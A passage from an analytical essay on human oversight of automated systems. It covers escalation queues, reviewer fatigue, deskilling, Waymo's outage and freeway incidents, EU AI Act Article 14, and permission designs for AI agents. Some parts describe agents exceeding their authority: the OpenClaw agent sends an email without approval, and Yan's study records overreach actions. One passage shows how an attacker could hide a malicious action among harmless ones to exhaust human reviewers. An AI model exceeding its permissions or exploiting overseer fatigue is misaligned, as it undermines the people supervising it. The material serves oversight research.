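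Random variation alone would hardly ever cause this. If each claim independently had a 10% chance of escalation, more than 60 would reach the reviewers in about 6% of hours, and 100 would almost never reach them in an hour. A manager who looked only at ordinary weeks would reasonably conclude that five reviewers were enough. But the flood makes hundreds of claims unusual on the same day, so escalations are no longer independent.

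Each way of dealing with the extra 40 claims an hour has a cost.

| What the insurer does | Result |
|---|---|
| Holds the claims until a reviewer is free | After every hour, 40 more families are waiting. |
| Lets the system's decisions stand | If these are typical flood claims, about 8 wrong decisions go out every hour. |
| Tells the reviewers to keep up | Each claim gets three minutes instead of five. |
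| Hires four more reviewers | The team keeps up, but in an ordinary week it has less than half a day's work each day. |

A defender of oversight could reply that Anna doesn't need to review every claim. Once she has seen the system misread silt in three files, she can suspend its authority over flood claims, which takes a minute. This is a good reply when errors share a cause. Suspending the system stops the wrong letters, but somebody still has to decide the claims, which all join the queue, so it solves the problem only if people can wait.

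### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had about 1,000 cars there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars drive themselves but request advice from a remote team when it is unclear how to proceed. The team doesn't take over the driving, and the car normally goes ahead once it has the advice.

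Waymo designed the cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car first sent the remote team a request to confirm its choice. With so many signals out, these requests spiked and formed a backlog. Some cars had to wait for an answer, which added to the congestion.

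City officials urged residents to stay off the roads, and Waymo paused its service that evening. It directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Axios reports that tow-truck operators spent hours removing Waymo cars. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, heard that some of the cars were blocking emergency vehicles and phoned the company's chief executive to ask that Waymo take its cars off the roads. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

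Waymo says it introduced the confirmation rules out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It is now "refining them to match our current scale". The rules had stayed the same while the fleet grew, so a citywide power cut could produce far more confirmation requests at once than it could have when the company wrote them.

Waymo's remedy is to give its cars more information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively", presumably with fewer requests to the remote team. Whether this is wise depends on how often the team's answers changed what a car did. If they rarely did, the requests added delay and very little safety, but if they often prevented mistakes, fewer requests will lead to more mistakes. In its account, Waymo does not report how often this happened, how large the team was or how long the cars waited.

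A shortage of staff may not be the whole explanation. Before Waymo published its account, experts told Axios they suspected that a loss of mobile coverage had cut the cars off from the remote team. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith adds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that sorting and assigning requests poorly can make delays longer than the shortage alone would. Some of the stopped cars were blocking others, so answering requests in order of arrival might do little good if the car at the front of the jam was the last to ask.

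Smith also thinks that a car's behaviour while it waits should affect how engineers classify it. If it continues safely or reaches a safe stopping place, it can count as level 4 on the industry's scale, meaning it doesn't depend on a person to take over. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Smith would call it level 3. The difference may be small for a single car on a quiet street, but many cars pausing at once can hold up an ambulance.

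The power cut was a severe but foreseeable test. Missy Cummings, a former adviser at the US road-safety regulator, told Axios that it was "not an edge case" because California loses power all the time.

### How much to escalate

It seems sensible to escalate more cases when a system gets worse and fewer when its reviewers fall behind. After a flood, both happen at once. The queueing model of Wang and Rachev gives a rule for weighing the two. In the model, each case arrives with a risk score s, the software is in a more or less reliable state θ, and q cases are already with the reviewers or waiting for them. The firm should escalate a case if

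A(s, θ) ≥ h + [V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ)]

A(s, θ) is the expected cost of letting the software decide, h is the direct cost of a review, and V is the firm's expected future cost. The part in brackets is therefore the cost of adding one case to the queue, mostly from delaying other cases. Wang and Rachev call this the shadow price of capacity and prove that it never falls as the queue grows. As a result, the risk score at which escalation is worthwhile rises or stays the same as the queue gets longer.

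In their simulation, a review costs 2, and letting the software decide costs 50s² in the reliable state and 100s² in the unreliable one. The firm should then escalate any case with a risk score above these levels, if we suppose for illustration that the shadow price is either 0 or 6:

| | Shadow price 0 | Shadow price 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable software | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Unreliable software | 0.14 | 0.28 |

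Unreliable software lowers the threshold in both columns, but a long queue can raise it by more. A firm that goes from reliable software and idle reviewers to unreliable software and a long queue should raise its threshold from 0.20 to 0.28 and escalate a smaller share of cases, even though its software has become worse.

A decline in reliability also doesn't always justify more escalation at a given queue length. If the firm expects the bad period to last, it also expects more cases to need review, so its reviewers' time becomes more valuable now. Wang and Rachev prove that the firm should escalate at least as much as before if the immediate rise in risk outweighs this effect. This condition is strict because it must hold even for the safest cases, where unreliability adds almost no risk. It is sufficient but not necessary, and in the simulation the best policy did escalate more when the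 software was unreliable.

A firm's safety standard may require a person to decide certain cases. Wang and Rachev average this required workload over good and bad periods, weighting each by its share of the time. If the average exceeds what the reviewers can clear, no threshold helps, and the firm must either break its standard or let the queue grow without limit.

If the insurer's standard requires review of 50 claims an hour in ordinary times and 100 after a flood, and floods take up a share p of the time, the condition for five reviewers to cope is

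50(1 − p) + 100p < 60

The reviewers can cope in the long run if p, the share of time under flood conditions, is below 20%. The theorem guarantees that the average queue is then finite, but it can still be very long, and families could wait weeks. Two weeks of flood conditions would leave 3,200 claims waiting, and the reviewers would need another eight weeks to clear them.

The simulation shows how much a flexible threshold might help by comparing three policies for content moderation, where software and reviewers look for harmful posts.

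| Policy | Average cost | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.4 | 40.9% |
| Threshold that follows the queue only | 27.0 | 4.7% |
| Threshold that follows the queue and the software's reliability | 26.1 | 2.5% |

Nearly all the saving came from adjusting to the queue. Adjusting to reliability as well cut the cost by less than 4%, but it nearly halved severe errors. The fixed threshold looks like a weak baseline because its five reviewers were almost idle, with an average of only 0.22 cases under review or waiting. The paper also gives the team's capacity as 7.5 cases a minute, but five reviewers at 1.2 each would clear only 6. The direction of the results is therefore more trustworthy than their size.

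### Reviewers who tire

Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers are always right and never tire, and they suggest studying fatigue in later work. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates reviewers who do tire, using 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Turan labelled 42 of them safe and 83 dangerous, meaning that they needed approval or should be blocked. A guard program gives each action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold.

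The reviewer in the simulation catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a capacity C. Each review beyond C lowers the chance of catching one by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. If C is 25, the chance is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
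|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When capacity is 25, about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions get through at the best setting and 47 when the reviewer sees every action. Escalating too few actions lets the guard's mistakes through, while escalating too many tires the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and the result follows from that assumption. If the simulated reviewer never tired, escalating everything would catch every dangerous action. Turan says that this is a modelling result. The model also leaves out breaks and shift changes, and including them would favour more escalation. On the other hand, real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. In the nearest evidence from people, Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands late in long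 sessions, though fatigue may not have been the cause.

The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones give the attack a 40% chance of getting past the reviewer. If the guard escalates 26%, the attack starts to succeed only when the attacker sends about 100. A fraud ring could try this on the insurer by submitting dozens of odd but honest-looking small claims on the morning of a large false one.

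Both models give the insurer a reason not to escalate every flood claim to the same five people, but they don't show that it should accept the software's decisions on the claims it doesn't escalate. The insurer could borrow examiners from another office, rotate them through the queue, or pay every flooded family a first instalment before deciding the full claim. The models leave out these options because they fix the number of reviewers and allow only two choices, the software's decision or a full review.

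### Whether overseers keep their skill

The third premise is that people can still do the work when the system can't. The evidence that has attracted the most attention comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The centres used the tool only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

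The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years in the job.

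The study compared two periods rather than randomising patients, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took in more patients from their waiting lists, and those patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, which would happen if part of those centres' earlier lead had been luck. The study found no drop in the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, but doctors find so few of these that it could easily have missed a change.

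Detection with AI in the second period was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate without AI in the first. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors who had already come to depend on it. The lower rate could also occur if the second group of patients had fewer adenomas.

Even if AI caused the fall in adenoma detection, the doctors may not have lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They also argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in skill over a few months. They use this argument to rule out other causes of the fall, but it also makes it less likely that the doctors forgot how to find adenomas. A lapse in attention seems more plausible, and it might pass quickly if the AI were taken away.

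A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested roughly that. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Its rates are based on examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so they can't be compared directly with the Polish ones.

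| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may be temporary. But their trial is too small to rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

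AI might even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small retrospective study, compared doctors who had trained with AI with others who had trained conventionally. Those who trained with AI did better in examinations they later performed themselves. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study. The third premise is therefore uncertain, at least in medicine, and the common claim that AI erodes expertise is stronger than these results support.

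Human oversight matters most when the AI is unavailable or not working as usual, which is also when an overseer who has come to depend on it is least able to help. Some people argue that lost skill doesn't matter if the person and the AI together find more disease, and this is reasonable as long as the AI is available and works as usual. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre put this view as "who cares if more cancer is identified", but also raised the worry that a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale without supervision.

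Unlike the doctors, Anna may have kept all her skill with burst pipes and still know very little about silt. A change in conditions can be as unfamiliar to the overseer as to the system, so the insurer shouldn't assume that whoever receives an escalated flood claim can judge it.

For familiar claims, audits could keep examiners in practice, because an auditor has to decide each claim from the beginning. But auditing one claim in a hundred takes nearly one full-time examiner. If the insurer took that time from its five reviewers, they could clear only 50 escalated claims an hour, which is the ordinary load, so any rise in escalations would start a backlog. The insurer would need a sixth examiner to do the audits and keep its spare review capacity.

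### The power to intervene and the reason to

During the San Francisco power cut, the people who could see the problem often could not fix it. Waymo's remote staff could advise a car but not drive it. Smith speculates that the staff may have answered but the cars' software accepted none of their suggestions. City officials had to go through the company, and Lurie later asked for a direct line of communication.

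An overseer who can intervene may still have reasons not to. If Anna halts the insurer's system for an hour, 500 claims stop and her manager will want to know why. If she lets 25 errors through in the same hour, it may be months before anyone finds them, and nobody may connect them with her. She has more to fear from a false alarm than from a missed failure, even though the missed failure does more harm. Targets for the number of claims cleared per hour would make her even more reluctant to halt the system.

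The obstacles don't always stop people from intervening. Staff at the child-welfare hotline overrode wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval. But they handled one case at a time, and each override affected only that case. It takes more courage to shut down a whole system because of a suspicion.

### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is meant to secure some of the four premises. Its rules on overriding and stopping a system relate to the fourth premise, and the European Commission's text also covers the first. The developer must supply a high-risk system in a way that lets overseers understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and watch for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". For systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before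 anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. The Act covers time in less detail. Oversight measures must be in proportion to the risks and the system's autonomy, but the article sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee.

To address over-reliance, the developer must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, because a person can be aware of a bias and still have it. On a narrow reading, a warning on the screen and an hour of training might be enough. But the article opens by requiring that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and the two requirements together could mean that the developer must show that overseers do catch errors.

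The delayed start in December 2027 applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and recruitment. The amendment that made the change, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, until 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A lender's older system could therefore remain exempt even if it started receiving entirely different applications and its results became much worse, as long as nobody significantly changed its design.

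The insurer's system is probably outside it too. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe the insurance entry on the list as covering risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, whereas this system handles household claims.

### Whether such rules give false comfort

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world that call for people to oversee governments' algorithms. More than half were laws or proposed laws, including the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act. He makes two criticisms:

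1. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms, but the great majority of the research suggests that they can't do so reliably.
2. Because of this, the policies make it easier to adopt bad algorithms. An agency can answer objections to a faulty tool by pointing to the person in charge of it, and when the tool does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

The second criticism is more original, and it doesn't follow from the first alone. A useless safeguard might only waste money, but it becomes harmful if it persuades people to accept a tool they would otherwise have rejected. Green shows that many policies allow algorithms only if a human is involved, which makes this likely. But to measure how often it happens, we would need to know which tools governments would have rejected without the promise of oversight.

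He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public then reviews the justification, and the agency may not use the algorithm until it has approval. Adding an overseer shouldn't make a tool acceptable if it is untrustworthy or violates basic rights. He doesn't conclude that governments should leave algorithms unsupervised or never use them.

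Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it treats the overseer as one safeguard among several. It says that oversight should deal with risks "in particular where such risks persist" after the Act's other requirements have been applied, and it names over-reliance as a danger, so its drafters didn't assume perfect overseers. Defenders can also point out that the research is less uniform than Green's summary suggests. The hotline staff improved on a faulty tool, and a tenth of the bail judges did better than the algorithm they oversaw.

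These answers meet the first criticism better than the second. Other safeguards don't stop an organisation from blaming its overseer when something goes wrong, and override rates didn't show which judges belonged to the useful tenth. Green would want evidence about a particular group of overseers and a particular tool before anyone relies on them. Article 14 could come close to requiring this if regulators read "effectively" as something a developer has to demonstrate. If they accept a stop button and a training certificate as sufficient, his criticism will apply in full.

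Green's criticism is also narrow, because he defines human oversight as a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. That definition excludes audits, limits on what a system may do, and the power to withdraw it, and none of his evidence counts against these measures.

Before conditions change, an organisation can collect some of the evidence he asks for. After the San Francisco power cut, the car-safety expert Philip Koopman told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. The insurer could run a similar drill on a normal day by sending its reviewers 100 invented flood claims an hour, some with known errors. It would learn how many errors they catch in the morning and in the late afternoon, how long the queue becomes, and whether anyone suspends the system. Reviewers who knew about the drill would probably be more alert than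 usual, so the insurer would learn more from a bad result than from a good one.

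## Choosing how much authority to grant

If a drill showed that the reviewers missed most errors, the insurer would have to reconsider what its software may do alone, what a person must approve first, and what people should decide themselves. Since the 1970s, engineers have ranked such arrangements on scales from fully manual to fully automatic.

### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed the best-known scale while studying undersea vehicles and mechanical arms that people control remotely. It has ten levels, which researchers usually summarise like this:

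| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person if it decides to |
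| 10 | Acts and ignores the person |

The insurer's system works at level 6 if it holds each letter for a while before sending it, and at level 7 if it sends the letter at once and records it in a log. Requiring approval for flood claims moves those claims to level 5.

The level of automation can differ between parts of the same job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. After the flood, the insurer could let its software keep collecting photographs and estimating repair bills, but withdraw its authority to decide claims and send letters. The software would still save examiners much of the work. Parasuraman and colleagues advised designers to judge a level of automation first by its effects on people, such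 as workload and loss of skill, and then by the automation's reliability and the harm its errors could do.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a newer scale, with five levels named after the user's role. It describes how an agent might handle the same request at different levels, using a report on the economic impact of generative AI as the example. An operator plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms. A collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over its part at any time. A consultant comments on the agent's plan and asks for changes, but may have no way to take over. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it can't resolve, and an observer watches it make every decision. The name "approver" is misleading, because someone who approves every action has far more control than the approver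 on this scale.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of authority separately from its capability. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every action, and a weak one can safely run alone on a simple task.

### What a single scale leaves out

Two systems with the same level of autonomy can pose very different risks. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision. It has high autonomy but low agency, which they define as the capacity to act on an intention and which depends on the agent's tools. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) develops this distinction into two five-level scales, one for how people and agents share control and one for how far the agent's actions reach. It treats reversibility as a property of the action, so a person's approval doesn't make a payment easier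 to recover.

The level numbers also mean little without the name of the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey that compares several scales, includes one on which the AI becomes a collaborator at level 3, while on Feng and colleagues' scale the user is a collaborator at level 2.

Defenders of levels of automation can accept these points and still find the levels useful for describing who acts and when, as long as designers choose a level for each task and separately record what the system can do and whether anyone can undo its actions.

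A different criticism is that levels of automation predict human performance poorly. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber that the models behind the levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The dispute centres on the "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves routine performance but makes people do worse when it fails, just as taller trees fall harder. A review of 18 studies found this pattern, along with reduced workload. Jamieson and Skraaning later found no such trade-off among trained crews in a simulated nuclear plant.

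Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, reply that the experiment did not test the lumberjack effect, because a valve failed in the simulation while the automation that helped the crews respond kept working. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, and it had only eight crews in each condition, so it could have missed a real difference. These are good reasons to doubt the result, but Wickens and colleagues concede that the studies in their review lacked professionals in complex real settings, and they leave open whether the effect occurs there.

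If the effect occurs in claims offices, a high level of automation would serve the insurer well in ordinary weeks and badly after a flood. The best level would then depend on both the system's average accuracy and how often conditions change.

### Trusting advice and granting authority

People can think well of an agent's work and still not want it to act without asking. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can handle files and send messages. After each task, the students gave ratings from 1 to 5.

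| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline among documents | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Trust was 0.85 points lower for the email than for the internship task, and the wish to approve was 2.15 points higher. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking. One had told it to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", in which people accept the quality of an action but regret that the agent took it without their permission.

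Students trusted the agent about as much on the submission check as on the easy tasks. Pochampally and colleagues had expected this check to carry the highest stakes, because a mistake could mean handing in the wrong version of graded work. They labelled both this task and the email irreversible, but in the submission check the agent only gave advice, and the student could look at the file before handing it in. The comparison is therefore clearer evidence of a difference between advising and acting than of an effect of irreversibility.

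The email also received the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may reflect worse work. And the students gave their ratings just after the agent had surprised them, which probably increased their wish to approve. A study that varied reversibility while keeping the task the same would be more convincing.

It makes sense to require more confidence in a system before letting it act alone than before using its advice, because a person who reads the advice has a chance to catch errors that would otherwise take effect. An examiner who is 90% confident in the system could therefore reasonably use its advice on a claim but refuse to let it decide the claim alone.

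### A rule for each task

The choice of arrangement depends on the error rate e, the loss L from an error that nobody corrects, and how much of that loss the organisation can recover by reversing the decision later. Let r be the share it recovers on average. This share is low if the decision can't be undone, but also if nobody is likely to notice the error in time. When the system acts alone, the expected loss per decision is

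X = eL(1 − r)

If a reviewer must approve each decision at cost c and catches a share d of the errors, the expected cost is c + (1 − d)X. A person could instead decide the case from the start at cost h. We assume for now that this person makes no mistakes.

Approval is then cheaper than letting the system act alone when X > c/d, which is the same as

e > c / (dL(1 − r))

Without reversal, this is the same as the earlier checking threshold. If reversal recovers half the loss, the threshold doubles. Approval costs less than having a person decide the whole case when X < (h − c)/(1 − d), because above that level the errors the reviewer misses cost too much.

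The table applies this to some of the insurer's tasks. As before, a check costs 1 and deciding a claim from scratch costs 2. The careful reviewer catches 80% of errors, and the weak one catches 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked.

| Task | Error rate | Loss | Share recovered | System acts alone | Careful reviewer approves | Weak reviewer approves | Person decides |
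|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a missing receipt | 10% | 1 | 50% | 0.05 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 2 |
| Pay for a broken window | 1% | 20 | 0% | 0.20 | 1.04 | 1.17 | 2 |
| Refuse a burst-pipe claim | 9% | 20 | 50% | 0.90 | 1.18 | 1.78 | 2 |
| Refuse a flood claim | 20% | 20 | 10% | 3.60 | 1.72 | 4.11 | 2 |
| Cancel a policy over suspected fraud | 5% | 400 | 25% | 15.00 | 4.00 | 13.96 | 2 |

If the reviewer is careful, the insurer should let the system act alone on the first three tasks, require approval before it refuses a flood claim, and leave cancellations to people. The error rate is lower for cancellations than for burst-pipe refusals, but an error in a cancellation does much more harm.

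Approval is never the cheapest arrangement with the weak reviewer. For any task, it can be the cheapest only if d > c/h, meaning that the reviewer's detection rate exceeds the cost of a check as a fraction of the cost of deciding the case. Here that fraction is 50%, and the weak reviewer catches only a seventh of the errors. The insurer should either save the money by doing without a reviewer or pay an examiner to decide the case.

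The weak reviewer also raises the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile. If an error costs 20 and nobody reverses it, that threshold rises from 6.25% to about 37%. The system could get a third of its flood claims wrong, and requiring approval would still cost more than it saved. The insurer still shouldn't let this continue, because a third of the families would get the wrong answer. More approval prompts can't solve the problem, so the insurer needs a better check.

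The check could be improved by allowing more time per claim, using a reviewer who knows what silt does to a house, or adding a separate program. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the commands that its testers saw. A program that did as well on flood refusals and cost 0.1 per claim would reduce the cost from 3.60 to about 0.50. But those commands were clearly dangerous, and a program that, like the first system, mistakes silt for a burst pipe would catch very few of the errors that matter.

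People who catch only 13.6% of errors may spend much less than 1 on each check. If a glance costs 0.1, glancing is the cheapest arrangement when the expected loss is between about 0.7 and 2.2. That range includes burst-pipe refusals, where glancing saves only about 0.02 per claim, but not flood refusals or cancellations. Quick approval is therefore least suitable for the decisions where organisations most want a person involved.

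The rule's simplifications matter after a flood. It assumes that unfamiliar claims are decided perfectly, which nobody does, and it leaves out queues and rare disasters.

### Approving each action or setting rules in advance

Each approval takes effort, so letting people state their wishes once seems attractive. Yan tested this with 113 people by comparing approval of each action (the part of the experiment described earlier) with two other designs. In one, a model reviewed each action and either allowed it or passed it to the participant. In the other, participants set standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside those four categories ran automatically.

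| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Prompts about overreach that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time. All three designs let through most of the actions the tasks required.

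Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. They therefore left most decisions for later, and then approved most of what the assistant proposed. They approved by hand 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. If they had approved these prompts only as often as the people who decided every action, the rules would have blocked about 61% of the overreach. That is roughly the share blocked in that group, so the higher approval rate accounts for the whole shortfall.

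Yan's data don't show why people approved more. Choosing a rule may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, or a prompt that followed from their own rule may have seemed more legitimate. The approval rate could also have risen because the most cautious people chose "never" and so saw fewer prompts, leaving more permissive people to answer them. That wouldn't reduce the total overreach blocked, though, because a "never" rule blocks the action too.

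The broad categories explain part of the preference for "ask". A rule against spending would have blocked both the airport ride the user wanted and the lounge pass nobody had requested. But both actions that read private information went beyond the task, and 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for that category, compared with 10 who chose "never". Those who chose "ask" didn't know what would happen that day, so they may have wanted to keep the choice open.

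Under automated review, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, but much of the protection was lost because they approved nearly half of them. Blocking everything the model referred would have stopped all the overreach, along with 3 of the 11 required actions.

Participants risked none of their own money or data, and a session took about 11 minutes. Yan also added people to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them. Participants reported about the same sense of control under all three designs, so an insurer shouldn't judge a permission system by whether examiners feel in control.

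Yan suggests showing people examples of what a rule would send back to them, and using their repeated decisions to propose narrower rules. When an action is easy to undo, the assistant could start a short countdown and go ahead unless the user cancels, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. By the rule above, this would not suit sending an email, which is hard to undo.

### Authority that changes with conditions

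When people grant an automated system authority that suits normal circumstances, they can also set the conditions under which that authority ends. The simplest condition restricts the system to certain domains, as Waymo's freeway service illustrates.

In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway routes to improve how its cars handled construction zones, but kept driving on ordinary streets (FOX Business, *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). A formal recall followed 13 incidents, and the cars were to avoid freeways until they received new software (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). In July, freeway rides resumed in Phoenix, with Miami, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area to follow (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

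The problem recurred when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The cars could still use city streets, as Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) notes. Waymo said that the Highway 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it also paused freeway rides in other states.

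The freeway restriction covers far more than the situations that went wrong, since most freeway miles have no construction closure. A rule against entering closures would be narrower, but the cars had already failed to stay out of them. A limit by domain works only if someone can reliably tell when the system has reached the boundary, and a freeway is easier to identify than a closed lane. The insurer has the same problem if it withdraws the software's authority over "flood claims", because the software may label them as burst pipes. It would do better to withdraw authority over every claim from the affected postcodes after the night of the flood, even though this will include some claims for other damage, such as broken windows.

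Authority can also expire when the system changes. The insurer could grant it to a particular version of the software, so that an update suspends it until examiners have reviewed the old claims on which the two versions disagree. If the new version treats window claims exactly as the old one did, there is little reason to suspend its authority over those. Updates meant to fix a fault also need testing, because the fault may remain. Waymo's incidents in construction zones, for example, continued after the company had taken corrective action.

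A system that has lost its authority can regain it through a period of probation. Waymo returned city by city in July, which limits the harm if something goes wrong. But a month of trouble-free driving in Phoenix is weak evidence about construction zones if the cars met few of them. It is better to measure probation in relevant cases than in weeks. The insurer could require 50 audited flood claims with no more than 5 errors. A system that is right on 95% of these claims would pass about 96% of the time, and one that is right on 80% would pass about 5% of the time. One that is right on 90% would still pass 62% of the time, so the insurer should ask for more cases if the difference between 90% and 95% matters.

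When a system returns to human approval automatically, no one needs the courage to press a stop button. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a separate check blocks actions it classifies as risky, and the agent then usually tries a safer approach. According to Anthropic, the tool goes back to asking the user for approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session.

Random errors alone would rarely trigger this fallback. In Anthropic's earlier test, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, twenty false blocks would take about 5,000 actions, and the chance of three particular actions in a row all being blocked would be about 1 in 16 million if errors were independent. In practice they won't be, because a user who really wants to delete hundreds of files will be blocked repeatedly for the same reason. The fallback works well in that case because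 the user knows what they want. It works less well when the agent is dangerous, because the person who takes over may catch fewer dangerous commands than the check did. That person should see what the check blocked and why before approving anything else.

The insurer could use the running score described earlier, calculated from audits, to trigger its own fallback. If it audited one claim in a hundred, or five an hour, the score would detect a general fall in accuracy from 95% to 80% after about six working hours, and would give a false alarm about every nine weeks. Sending all 500 claims an hour to five reviewers would create a backlog at once. A more practical fallback would hold refusals for a person to review but let the system keep making payments up to a modest limit, since paying a family too much usually does less harm than leaving them without money for repairs.

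### Who should set the trigger

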